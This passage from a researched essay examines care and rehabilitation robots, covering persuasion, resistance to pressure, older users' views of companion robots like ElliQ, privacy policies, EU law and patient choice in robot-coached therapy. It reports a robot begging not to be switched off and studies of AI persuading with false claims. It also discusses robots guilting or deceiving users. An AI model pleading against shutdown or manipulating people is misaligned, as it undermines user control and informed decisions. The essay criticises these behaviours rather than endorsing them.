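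Emotional appeals can also make refusal harder. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes an experiment in which 43 people were asked to switch off a Nao that they had just worked with. The robot said it was afraid of the dark and begged them not to. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took, on average, twice as long to switch it off as people whose robots had kept quiet.

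The participants had spent one session with the robot and did not need it. Someone who has lived with a robot for a year might find its pleading harder to ignore, though the experiment can't show that. Designers have no good reason to test this by making a robot plead with someone who wants it gone.

### Pressure that backfires

Pressure can also produce reactance, the urge to resist when people feel their freedom is being restricted. The man might have been about to put his shoes on, but now he doesn't want to walk because the robot told him he had to.

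Making a robot more expressive may increase the risk. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment that compared three persuaders: an artificial agent that wasn't a robot, a robot with a human-like face that spoke and blinked, and a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with emotion. The results suggest that more social cues caused more reactance, particularly in people who felt involved in the task. The man cares about his walk, so a robot's drooping head might annoy him more than it would someone who was indifferent.

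Even a picture of a robot may provoke reactance. *When artificial social agents try to persuade people* reports an online experiment in which participants read advice on saving energy when using a washing machine. They felt more reactance when a photo or short film of a robot accompanied the advice than when they saw only the text. The experiment also confirmed earlier findings about controlling language, which designers can avoid much more easily than giving a robot a body.

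Saunderson and his supervisor, Goldie Nejat, tested whether a robot is more persuasive as a boss or as a helper. As University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* explains, 32 volunteers did simple tasks, such as memorising a sequence, with a humanoid robot called Pepper. Pepper was the experimenter for some volunteers, while for others Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper was there to help. Pepper was generally less persuasive when it was in charge.

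Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that an authoritative Pepper persuaded around 25% of men and 45% of women, but the study had only 32 volunteers, so a few people could account for much of that difference. Saunderson suggests that people may not see a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel threatened by it.

Authority helped the robot in Manitoba and hurt it in Toronto, but the two experiments measured different things. The Manitoba experiment measured whether people kept renaming files, which they could do even if they thought the robot was wrong. The Toronto experiment measured whether people let the robot's suggestions influence their answers. An exercise robot that behaves like the one in Manitoba might get the man to walk round the block this morning without persuading him that walking is worthwhile, and he might then leave it unplugged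 next week.

Reactance gives designers a practical reason to avoid bossy robots, but it is a poor safeguard for autonomy because it depends on people noticing the pressure. A company that measured only reactance could reduce it by making the pressure harder to notice, for example by having the robot become a little less chatty after each missed walk. A lonely man might start walking more without knowing why. The company would record more walking and little reactance, even though the robot failed the test of whether he could see its influence.

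### What sounds like nagging to older people

Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues (2021), in *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, interviewed 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city and needed little help. They showed participants roughly minute-long videos of three companion robots. ElliQ, a tabletop robot, talks and makes suggestions without being asked. Vector is a small talking vehicle, and Biscuit is a furry robot dog that doesn't talk.

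Participants disagreed about ElliQ's suggestions. Beth (all names are pseudonyms) was lonely and liked the idea of a voice that "breaks the silence of the day". Lisa called its reminders "nagging" and worried that a person could feel pushed. Brianne thought constant interruptions and instructions might make her want to take an axe to it. Sarah found ElliQ engaging enough to say she would buy one, but she also associated it with losing control and said she did not need someone sitting in the room telling her what to do.

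People's feelings about ElliQ often matched their feelings about human visitors. Those who preferred solitude tended to dislike a robot that starts conversations. Even sociable people wanted to decide when company began and ended. Beth, for example, enjoyed visitors if they didn't stay too long.

Many preferred Biscuit, partly because they could be in charge of it. Some found its affection false. That objection is more serious when a person with dementia may mistake a robot pet for a living one.

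Several people also worried that help would weaken them. Jerry had taken on odd jobs at a café to get himself out of the house, and thought a device that switched lights on and off could make him lazier. Coghlan and colleagues suggest that a robot could remind people about medication only when they forget it, and offer them ways to remember it themselves.

Carmen worried that if someone came in and found her talking to a robot, they might think she was losing her mind and that it was time for her to move out. Even a polite robot could therefore lead her relatives to pressure her.

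Coghlan and colleagues warn that robots which increasingly act on their own initiative, especially against a person's wishes, may appear to practise "a machine-style of paternalism". But they don't consider every unrequested suggestion paternalistic. On the relational view of autonomy, advice that a person genuinely welcomes can support their self-government. The same reminder about a walk could therefore help Beth and intrude on Lisa, and a manufacturer can't know which of them will buy the robot.

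The interviews are better evidence of what people objected to than of how common each objection is. None of the interviewees had used the robots, and two of the videos were marketing films that may have made the robots seem more capable than they were. Some of the people who disliked ElliQ might get used to it, while other people might tire of a voice they first found comforting.

### What chatbots add

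Robots that use language models could argue much better than the Nao in Manitoba. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems changed people's views on British policies more than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters or professional canvassers did. They outperformed the debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6 percentage points. AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

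Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A robot would need about two minutes to say 294 words aloud, and few people would put up with that before a walk. The advantage may therefore be smaller in speech, though it isn't safe to assume so.

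The findings on accuracy matter more for care. People in these experiments were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The man can't be expected to notice if his robot invents a warning from his doctor. In experiments with 3,996 Americans, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could increase belief in conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, but was far less able to when they also told it to give only accurate information. Designers could give a care robot the same instruction, but they would still need to check its statements, and the instruction wouldn't stop the robot from sulking.

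A longer experiment is more reassuring about hidden influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this chatbot had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

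Neither Hackenburg's team nor Velez's tested robots or care recipients, and forming an opinion about policy is different from deciding to get out of a chair. Velez and colleagues expect chatbots to have less influence in ordinary life than in survey experiments because they can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, but a care robot can roll into the living room every morning and start one. The effects of a single conversation fade, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. But a robot that raises the same subject every day could keep influencing someone even if no single conversation has a lasting effect.

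### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans the sale and use of AI systems that work through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if two conditions hold. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

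A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. This ban, too, applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Both bans apply even if nobody intended this effect.

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, although the Act's rules on high-risk systems start later. Since August 2025, companies that break the bans have been liable to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

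The ban in Article 5 would clearly apply to a robot that frightened a confused woman into handing over her savings. The false claim about the man's doctor is a less clear case. It is deceptive and may get him to walk when he would otherwise have stayed at home, but a walk will usually do him good, so the claim probably doesn't cause the significant harm that the ban requires. The drooping head is even less likely to be covered. Article 5 therefore does little about manipulation for a person's own good, which is the kind that a care robot designed to help people is most likely to use.

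The Act's introductory text also says that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards such as the patient's explicit consent. This protects ordinary coaching, but it is less clear how it applies to a patient who agreed to an exercise programme without being told that the robot would act hurt when they skipped a day.

Article 5 also doesn't settle whether months of guilt, or growing dependence on a robot, could add up to significant harm. Loneliness isn't on its list of vulnerabilities, although it often accompanies age and disability. Regulators and courts will have to decide such cases, and other laws on consumer protection and consent to treatment may apply in the meantime. Before then, a health service that buys robots can require by contract that they not make false claims or act hurt when someone declines. It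 can also test a robot by declining its suggestions for a week before sending it to anyone's home.

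## Who controls the robot's presence, its reports and its records?

People sometimes live with a robot they didn't choose. Suppose the daughter of the man with the water tablet chose his robot. She pays the subscription and can check on her phone whether he has taken his tablet. He can decline a reminder, but she decides whether he has a robot, what it reports and when it is removed.

### Accepting the robot

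People often get the tabletop robot ElliQ through someone else. Customers can buy it as a gift for anyone over 60 in the United States, according to the FAQ on the ElliQ website. Governments also supply it. New York State announced in May 2022 that it would give residents more than 800 of the robots (WAMC, *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*, 2023). Local offices for the aging help pick the recipients, according to *New York State to Provide ElliQ to Over 800 Older Adults*, an announcement by the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics. By March 2026 the state had placed about 750 of roughly 900 robots, according to Associated Press figures in Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026). Intuition Robotics (2026) has since announced statewide reimbursement in Washington State.

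If the office that arranges a lonely woman's meals also offers her a free robot, she may worry about seeming ungrateful if she refuses. The offer should make clear that her other services don't depend on her answer.

She also needs honest information about the benefits. Greg Olsen, then acting director of New York's Office for the Aging, told WAMC that the programme had produced a 95% reduction in loneliness. The company itself claims that 95% of participants reported feeling less lonely, which could be true even if each of them felt only slightly better. The figure also excludes anyone who turned the robot down.

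A home trial lets people decide from experience whether they want a robot. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026) were recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with the ElliQ robot for about eight weeks. Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, says that if ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life, "that is a finding too". That attitude makes it easier for participants to say they don't like the robot.

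South Korea is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, a health ministry official said the government would move gradually from pilot smart homes and care facilities to supplying care robots, with support such as vouchers (The Korea Daily, *Care Robots*, 2026). A voucher could let an older person choose the robot, but if robots were supplied to a nursing home, the manager would probably choose. In a survey of 104 Koreans aged 65 and over, 29.8% worried that fewer people might visit them if they had a robot. A government could address that worry by guaranteeing that accepting a robot won't reduce anyone's hours of human care.

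### Limiting where and when it acts

People who accept a robot may still not want it in every room or at every hour. Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026), in *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, studied when a robot's help starts to feel like supervision. They interviewed 13 people aged 60 to 70 in Manchester, England, who sat in front of a panoramic screen showing a virtual living room. Each person tried two of four devices: a bodiless voice called House, an Alexa speaker, a robotic cat called Kitty and a humanoid robot called Ziggy.

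All four devices had the same abilities. In half of the tasks, participants made a request, such as asking whether they had taken their asthma medicine. In the other half, the device spoke first, for example by interrupting them in the bathroom because they might be dehydrated, or by bringing up how often they had been to the toilet.

Pemberton and colleagues sorted the reactions into four roles by whether people were open to a relationship with the device and how it seemed to affect their autonomy.

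| | Seems to reduce autonomy | Seems to preserve autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Open to a relationship | Carer: Kitty, Ziggy | Pet: Kitty, Alexa |
| Not open to one | Warden: Ziggy, House | Tool: Alexa, House |

A device seemed like a warden when it watched people and told them what to do without offering any company they valued. Ziggy's movement made this worse for Sarah (the names are pseudonyms), who felt threatened because she didn't know what it would do next. House could also seem like a warden, so a robot doesn't need a human shape, or any shape, to give that impression. Sarah wanted "a lot of control over how proactive the device is".

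Reactions to the same robot varied. Alice called Ziggy "a remote carer" with her best interests at heart, but also wanted it to be less "in your face". A manufacturer therefore can't prevent the problem just by giving the robot a friendlier body. Pemberton and colleagues recommend letting users adjust the robot's appearance and manner, and making monitoring opt-in.

People's feelings about a robot are an unreliable guide to how much privacy it gives them. Participants found constant monitoring more acceptable from a pet-like device, although Kitty, the robotic cat, could monitor them just as closely as Ziggy. *Privacy at Home* (2020) describes a similar result from an experiment by Caine, Šabanović and Carter, in which older adults did more to protect their privacy around a camera than around a mobile robot. A company could therefore make a monitoring robot more welcome by making it look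 like a pet, without reducing how much it monitors.

The Manchester interviews captured first impressions, in sessions averaging 76 minutes. Participants were fairly young for users of this technology and lived independently. Someone who had owned Ziggy for six months might find it merely dull or be much angrier about the remarks on toilet visits.

Liedo, who rejects robot paternalism towards competent adults, argues that a robot's unwanted presence matters even if it records nothing. She distinguishes data protection from "intimate privacy", the ability to be left alone when one wants to be. People need time unobserved to reflect and to feel safe and independent. A robot that stares, comes too close or gives no sign of what it is about to do can take that away. She therefore thinks users should always be able to tell the robot when to leave and where to go, or to stop what it is doing.

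She also passes on a recommendation that robots turn away when someone is naked or appears to be having a private conversation. However, the robot has to look or listen to detect either situation. Keeping it out of the bedroom unless the user calls it would protect privacy better.

Some people will want safety monitoring in the bathroom. In the Korean survey, safety checks during bathing and toilet use were the most popular single item, at 32.7%. A ban on bathroom monitoring would deny these people that help, but it doesn't necessarily require a robot with a camera. Pemberton and colleagues suggest using passive infrared sensors, which detect body heat, to spot falls.

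### Switching it off

According to ElliQ's FAQ, "there's no need to turn her off", because the robot goes silent and dims its screen at night. Many people will find that convenient, but someone may want it off during the day, for example when a friend comes round with bad news. The power button is small and sits at the back of the base, where a person with a tremor could find it hard to press.

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced plans for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. *China Really Doesn’t Want People to Fall in Love With Humanoid Robots* (Serrano, 2026) reports that users would get a one-click way to turn off a robot's emotional mode. Robots would also need explicit consent before intimate physical contact. A single click is a good standard for care robots too, but it should also be able to stop the robot's movement, speech, cameras and microphones.

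Users must also be able to switch the robot off without consequences. If the man's daughter gets an alert whenever his robot goes offline, and rings to ask why, he will soon leave it on to avoid the call. Her worry is reasonable, since silence might mean that he has fallen, but they could use a separate wearable alarm for falls. ElliQ's makers say that it isn't an emergency device, so nobody should have to keep it running for emergencies.

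### What it records and who finds out

Under Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy*, last updated in June 2025, anyone who uses the ElliQ robot is taken to agree to the collection of personal information, including some health information. Anyone who objects to any of the terms may not use the robot. The policy also gives the company more freedom than a reader of the FAQ might expect.

| | FAQ | Privacy policy |
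|---|---|---|
| Video | The cameras detect movement and work for video calls and selfies, but don't otherwise record the user | The company may collect the contents of interactions, including video and audio |
| Access | Only ElliQ has access to what it collects | The company processes the information and may share it with contractors |
| Relatives and carers | They get certain information only if the user explicitly instructs ElliQ to share it | The company may also share information in an emergency, "with or without notice" |
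| HIPAA, the US health-privacy law | The company is "HIPAA compliant" | The service isn't subject to HIPAA, but the company tries to adopt its rules |

Some of these differences may have innocent explanations, since a video call has to transmit video and a company can follow a law voluntarily. But a woman who read only the FAQ would have the wrong idea of who might learn about her, so she couldn't give informed consent.

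The legal difference matters most when a robot moves from a clinic to a home. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (2016) describes a hypothetical 60-year-old woman with early-onset Alzheimer's disease who uses a robot in a study supervised by her doctor, likes it and buys it. Federal privacy law then no longer protects her data, and data brokers buy information about her decline. Intuition Robotics promises never to make money from personal data, but if another company buys the business, users' data will be among the assets it acquires.

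People care who holds a robot's data as well as what it contains. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a community study of robots for wellbeing, members of one discussion group said they wouldn't use such a robot if their employer could see the data. They thought a healthcare provider might be different because they trusted existing healthcare protections more.

ROB-IN, the home robot Liedo studies, could pass what it learns about people's health to doctors and relatives. She doesn't think a signed consent form is enough, and wants the user to take part throughout and to have a high level of control over who learns what. Health information should also be understandable, relevant to the person's care and something they want to know, because people have a right not to know. The man with heart failure might want his nurse to follow his symptoms without the robot announcing each morning that they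 are getting worse. He and the nurse should agree beforehand on what she would tell him if she saw something urgent.

ElliQ has one good mechanism for sharing control with families. In Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Connect*, an app for people the user has added as contacts, a relative can suggest a reminder and the user decides whether to approve it. But the app also lets relatives see the status of reminders and track medication adherence. A man may be happy for his daughter to suggest an eight o'clock reminder without wanting her to know what he did about it, so a robot should ask his permission for each separately.

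### What a carer needs to know

The daughter may have good reasons for wanting reports. If she lives three hours away and her father has fallen twice, she may not be able to support his living alone unless she knows he got up each morning. Without the reports, the family might start looking at nursing homes, where he would have far less privacy. Monitoring can therefore help him stay at home, which may matter more to him than avoiding the sensor.

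Paid carers also have needs. The 115 nursing-home workers in a Korean survey rated moving and lifting people as their heaviest burden, at 72.3 points out of 100. The robot function they wanted most, at 39.1%, was walking support to prevent residents from falling. Such a robot could reduce the strain on aides' backs and let residents go out more often, but residents would never walk alone.

People find it hard to refuse monitoring when the alternative is moving out, and a frightened relative can present that choice too early. A fairer approach is to identify what the carer fears and share only the information that would help with that fear.

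| The daughter's worry | Enough to share | No need to share |
|---|---|---|
| He has fallen in the bathroom at night | An alert if he hasn't come out after an agreed time | Pictures, or how often he goes |
| He is ill or hurt in the morning | One message that he is up | When he woke, or who was with him |
| He has stopped taking his tablets | A message to his nurse after two missed days, as he has agreed | Each refusal and his reasons |
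| He is lonely | Whatever he tells her when she rings | His conversations with the robot |

The robot's user should control its settings, even if a relative pays for it. The relative could propose a change, as relatives can propose reminders on ElliQ, but it would take effect only when the user approved it. The user should be able to see every message the robot has sent and cancel any permission without giving a reason. Permissions should also expire every few months unless the user renews them, because people forget what they agreed to after a bad fall.

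An emergency exception is reasonable if the user has chosen which events trigger it and who gets the alert. The robot should tell the user when it sends an alert, so that they can say if it was a false alarm.

The daughter is also free to tell him honestly that she can't go on being his only emergency contact without a morning message. He might then accept the message, or ask a neighbour to knock. But she can't turn the message on without telling him. Tracking someone with dementia who wanders is a harder case, because the person may not understand the permission or remember giving it.

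### Ending its use

Getting rid of a robot can take more effort than accepting it. ElliQ customers have a 30-day trial, after which they can cancel at any time but have to send the robot back. Anyone who hasn't returned it within 45 days of cancelling owes $1,500. Even after the robot is returned, the company keeps personal information for at least six years after the person stops using the service. To have it deleted sooner, the user has to contact customer support and withdraw consent, and the company can still keep data it needs for legal reasons.

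A better procedure would offer data deletion at cancellation. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) lists deleting or archiving data as a step in retiring a robot, along with supporting users who have grown attached to it. It also argues for forgetting while the robot is still in use, because old records can keep it adapting to how a person used to be.

Sometimes families lose a robot because the company behind it closes. Moxie was a $799 robot that held open-ended conversations with children, many of them autistic. Maja Matarić, who had helped define socially assistive robotics in 2005, co-founded its maker, Embodied. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* reported that an investor had pulled out of a crucial funding round at the last minute. Moxie depended on cloud services and would stop working when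 they did. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* described how families had to prepare their children to say goodbye.

None of those families had decided they were finished with the robot. In the families Zhao (2025) studied, by contrast, the children had outgrown a reading robot called Luka. Some made up bedtime stories for it or used it to soothe a younger sibling. Zhao would like better rituals for parting with such robots, but a family can choose when to part with one only if it still works.

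ElliQ has the same weakness as Moxie. Under Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use*, the robot needs an account, an internet connection and a paid subscription. A state that places hundreds of these robots in lonely people's homes could require the company to give several months' notice before closing, keep basic functions running without its servers, and set money aside for the transition. UTMB's participants should know before they start whether they can keep the robot after eight weeks.

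Nobody has a good answer yet to what should happen to a companion robot and its data when its owner dies. The robot may hold years of conversations, including things the owner said about the relatives who are clearing the house. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) quotes Clara Xi, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, as saying "We don't know the answers." She is running a participatory study with older people on the question.

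UBC's *Where should our digital data go after we die?* describes a study whose participants had mostly not thought about that question. When they saw some options, they preferred those that gave them control over what they passed on, and they clearly disliked the idea of an AI replica that would talk to later generations. A robot that has learned its owner's stories and turns of phrase could easily become such a replica, so it should do so only if the owner asked for it.

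Deleting everything would be a safe default for the conversations, but a family might lose photographs or a recording of their father's voice. The man could decide what to keep when he sets up the robot. He might leave his daughter the photographs and have the company delete the conversations, and he should be able to change those instructions at any time without telling her.

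## Whose goals should a rehabilitation robot serve?

Most people who have had a stroke want to use their weak arm again, so a robot that coaches them through arm exercises usually serves a goal they already have. But retraining an arm takes many repetitions, and a woman who wants to cook again may be sick of lifting jars within days. If the robot lets her stop, it respects what she wants that day but may leave her less able to cook later. If it presses her to go on, it overrides her refusal, though its designers can say that it is carrying out her own plan, which is a stronger justification than most robots would have.

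### Three choices a coach can leave open

The woman's goal is what she is recovering for. A therapist can tell her whether lifting a full pan by June is realistic, but not whether cooking matters more to her than driving.

The therapist and the patient share the choice of exercise and its difficulty more evenly. The therapist knows which movements retrain an arm, and that a patient left to herself may use her good arm instead, while the patient knows which exercises hurt or bore her. It is sensible for the therapist to draw up a set of useful exercises and let the patient pick from it.

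The patient should decide whether to go on now, because only she can feel how tired she is and nobody else can do the repetitions for her.

A robot can allow someone one of these choices but not the others. Being able to pick from twelve games does little to make up for not being able to end the session.

### What four robots let patients decide

*A robot goes to rehab* (Feingold-Polak, Barzel and Levy-Tzedek, 2021) describes seven games for stroke patients at a rehabilitation centre in Israel. Patients handle real cups, keys, purses and kitchen jars while Pepper, the humanoid robot from the Toronto experiments, gives instructions and feedback. After several rounds, a patient presses a green button to move up a level or a red one to stay. The programme sets the game for the first 14 sessions, and the patient chooses it in the fifteenth.

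Heart patients in Bogotá have less to decide. Céspedes, Irfan and colleagues (2021), in *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World*, put a Nao beside a clinic treadmill. It encourages the patient every five minutes, asks every seven how hard the exercise feels, and speaks up if the patient looks down. Staff set the treadmill's speed and slope. They also work out a limit for the patient's heart rate:

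limit = (maximum rate − resting rate) × effort + resting rate

If a man's maximum heart rate is 150 beats a minute, his resting rate is 70 and staff set his effort at 60%, his limit is 118. At 50%, it would be 110. A doctor could let him choose between those two limits on the day, but the clinic in Bogotá sets the limit.

Two other systems are for people with Parkinson's disease, which makes movements smaller and slower. *A novel socially assistive robotic platform for cognitive-motor exercises* (2023) describes a pair of small robots that light up and move around a table while patients reach to press them. In King of the Bongos, patients press in time to a song they have chosen. In Traffic Light, they press on green and hold back on red, and in Simon Says, they repeat a sequence of colours. After trying all three games, patients choose one to play again.

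Lamsey, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Stretch with Stretch*, used an earlier model of the Marquises' robot, with a soft pad on its arm that people touch with a hand, foot or knee. The system, which its developers later named ZEST-E, is at the edge of what counts as socially assistive, because the exercise involves touching the robot. It works out where to hold the pad from the person's body and range of movement, then adjusts the position using a difficulty factor *F* between 0 and 1:

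target = easiest position + *F* × (hardest position − easiest position)

For a seated kick, the hardest pad position is 15 centimetres further forward and 50 centimetres higher than the easiest. The robot counts the kicks in each 30-second set. An excellent count raises *F* by 0.2, which moves the pad 3 centimetres forward and 10 centimetres up, and a poor count lowers *F* by 0.2, which moves the pad back and down by the same amounts.

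The robot announces these changes but does not ask the user about them. A user who wants an easier kick can get one by kicking slowly until the count drops. Like the medication-sorting robot, this one can mistake a bored user for one who is struggling.

| Robot coach | What the patient decides | What staff, researchers or software decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper, after a stroke | When to move up a level, rest or stop; the last session's game | The games for the first 14 sessions; the starting level |
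| Nao, for heart patients | How to rate the effort; when to call for help | The treadmill's speed and slope; the heart-rate limits |
| Table robots, for Parkinson's | The song; the final exercise | The first three exercises; how difficulty changes with the score |
| ZEST-E, for Parkinson's | When to take a break | The six exercises; the position of the pad |

None of these robots asks patients what they want to be able to do, though adding that question would take little work. The woman who misses cooking could tell Pepper that she wants to put a full jar back on the middle shelf, and the robot could then explain which games train that movement and which don't.

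### What people pick when they can

People do not always pick the exercise they like best. In the first group to try the table robots, five of the six patients liked King of the Bongos most, but three people picked Traffic Light for their final set because it was simple enough to be clear and engaging. A woman who described herself as competitive picked Simon Says, which she found hard, to prove she could improve.

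Similarly, half of the 18 patients who finished the stroke study said their favourite game was the Escape Room, a story game in which they open drawers and locks to find Pepper's keys and credit card. But no more than three of them picked it for the last session. Half of the Pepper group chose one of two timed cup-arranging games.

Software that learned what people enjoyed and then chose for them would therefore have got many of these choices wrong. People may want a challenge, or a second try at something they failed at last week.

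Four of the 18 stroke patients wanted the system to judge their abilities and adjust the training itself. Letting it do so would respect their wishes, as long as they could take the decision back. A robot could ask, "Shall I change the level for you from now on?" and keep the red and green buttons working.

### Did patients keep going, and did they recover?

The stroke trial measured adherence and function, and came close to measuring patients' sense of choice. Feingold-Polak and colleagues randomly assigned 24 patients to train with Pepper or with a computer screen that gave the same instructions, for 15 sessions over five to seven weeks. A pandemic lockdown cut training short for four patients. Two of the other 20 quit, both from the screen group. The researchers took this as a sign that a robot motivates people more than a computer does, but two dropouts are too few to show that.

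Patients who trained with Pepper also rated their desire to continue higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.6, though chance could explain the difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in their answers about whether they had been able to control the system.

The full trial had 33 patients, including a third group that received only usual care. Arm function improved significantly in the Pepper group but not in the other two, and everyone in the Pepper group improved by a clinically meaningful amount on a standard arm test. These results are promising, but only 26 people finished the trial, and a significant change in one group but not in another does not by itself show that the groups differ.

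In Bogotá, Céspedes and colleagues measured adherence and function but not choice. Fifteen patients did 36 sessions of a treadmill programme with a robot coach, and 15 did the same programme with sensors but no coaching. Three patients dropped out of the robot group and five dropped out of the other. Patients with the robot also had better heart-rate recovery, which is how far the pulse falls in the first minute after exercise.

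The groups were not well matched. Among the patients who finished, six of the 11 with the robot were obese, compared with none of the nine without it. Being in a study may also have mattered more than having a robot. Patients with the robot took 4.6 months on average to finish and those without it took 4.7, while 14 patients outside the study had taken 5.7.

The Parkinson's studies came earlier and tested whether people would accept the robots. Sixteen patients used the table robots for one session each. Their median rating was 5 out of 5 for enjoyment and 4.5 for willingness to use the robots long term, although the youngest patients in the two test groups, aged 45 and 40, rated enjoyment at 2 and 1. The researchers recorded speed and accuracy in the games but did not measure adherence, clinical function or patients' sense of choice.

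Lamsey and colleagues did not measure these either. After about an hour of exercise, their ten participants found the robot useful and easy to use. Ratings for enjoyment and for intending to use it leaned positive, but not by enough to rule out chance.

*Robot-led Rehabilitative Exercise for People with Parkinson's Disease* (Lamsey, 2026), a later work on ZEST-E, studies adherence, meaning how closely people keep to the prescribed form of a movement. Good form is not evidence that people keep exercising, because someone can do ten perfect kicks on Monday and none for the rest of the week.

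Neither trial can show the effect of choice. Patients using Pepper and patients using the screen had the same buttons, and in Bogotá staff set the treadmill for both groups. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same robot and let only half of them choose their exercises.

### When adherence and autonomy come apart

Some of this evidence fits the prediction that people keep doing what they endorse. Among stroke patients, believing that the training was helping correlated strongly with willingness to continue (0.77). This doesn't show which came first, since people who like a programme may also judge it more favourably.

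*Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* (Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek, 2022) reports on interviews with 16 patients from the trial, nine of whom had trained with Pepper. One patient said the robot was very helpful because it got them to do exercises they would not do on their own. If the patient wanted to do those exercises but had trouble getting started, the robot improved both adherence and autonomy by helping them carry out their own decision.

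Two of the nine were firmly dissatisfied, and one said that the robot had contributed nothing to their rehabilitation. But nobody in the Pepper group quit by choice, so these two would count as successes if judged by attendance alone. They may have kept coming because they hoped the robot would eventually work, or because they didn't want to let the clinic down.

A heart patient in Bogotá reported feeling "more compelled" to exercise because the robot was monitoring them. The English translation may be stronger than the patient's own words, and another patient said the robot had given them confidence. Still, exercising because a robot is watching is closer to what self-determination theory calls controlled motivation. That motivation may not last once the programme ends and the robot stays at the clinic.

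Missed sessions are just as hard to interpret. Céspedes and colleagues counted people as dropouts if they missed three sessions in a row without justification. They also list reasons earlier studies found for leaving cardiac programmes, including work, awkward travel, depression and anxiety about the exercise. More encouragement from a robot would not suit a man who needs transport to the clinic, or one who has chosen, perhaps reasonably, to walk his dog instead.

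Autonomy and adherence often go together, but neither is a reliable sign of the other. When they conflict, a competent adult's decision should come first, because the exercise plan has authority only if the patient agrees to it. As with other refusals, the robot can follow up once, perhaps by offering a shorter exercise, and should then stop. If a patient keeps attending sessions but seems to get nothing out of them, a therapist should ask whether she wants to continue, preferably when the robot isn't in the room.

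Conflict can also arise when a patient wants to do more than the plan allows. At a lower warning level, the Bogotá robot asks whether the patient feels well and calls staff only if the answer is no. At the critical limit, it calls them without asking and repeats the call until someone touches its head. This division is reasonable because the robot calls staff without adjusting the treadmill, so the patient can argue their case to someone who understands heart conditions.

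### Where clinicians and patients disagree

A patient's plan may also contain things that only the professionals wanted. For *Socially Assistive Robots for Parkinson's Disease*, Bar-On, Mayo and Levy-Tzedek (2023) held focus groups with 12 clinicians. The clinicians were positive about robots in patients' homes, especially for practising exercises and helping with everyday activities, but insisted that a robot should add to their work and not replace it. Nine patients and nine relatives then rated how far they agreed with the clinicians' statements.

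The sharpest disagreement was over using a robot as a companion or to help with eating, and the patients and relatives objected to both. A clinician may think a robot could help a man who seems lonely and whose tremor makes him spill his soup, but the man may feel that the machine is taking his wife's place at dinner.

Several people who tried the table robots still wanted them to be friendly, and asked for a greeting, some encouragement or a conversation during training. A robot can do this and remain a coach, but if it is presented as a companion, it may look like a substitute for visitors.

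Interviews with stroke patients gave similar results. Seven of the nine patients who trained with Pepper trusted it to do its job, but only four thought well of its social skills. Four of the nine preferred a human therapist, three preferred the robot and two had no preference. One patient said getting therapy with the robot was like winning a prize, but also wanted "a human being sitting in front of me".

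Eighteen patients and relatives can't represent everyone with Parkinson's disease, and some people would enjoy a robot's company. But clinicians evidently can't reliably identify those people. A clinic that lends someone an exercise robot should leave its companion features off until the patient asks for them.

Seeing what a robot does can also change people's views. Céspedes and colleagues cite research by Winkle and others in which healthcare staff who doubted these robots became more positive after seeing the benefits. Patients should get the same chance to watch or try a robot before anyone adds it to their treatment.

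Relatives have goals too. One 75-year-old man who tried the table robots said, "My wife will make sure I will use it every day." She is helping him keep to his own plan if he has asked her to do this, but otherwise she has one more thing to pressure him about.

### A session that ends early

Suppose the woman who wants to cook again is in her ninth session with Pepper. She is playing the Kitchen Game, in which patients arrange jars on shelves. The first level has three light jars and one low shelf, and the seventh has nine jars, weighing up to 400 grams, and shelves at three heights. Sessions usually last at least 30 minutes, but after 18 minutes she has reached the fourth level and says she wants to stop.

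The robot should pause the game at once, without asking the patient to finish the round. Feingold-Polak and colleagues' system already saves her place, so she loses nothing by stopping. The robot can then ask one question: "Would you like a rest, a different game, or to finish for today?"

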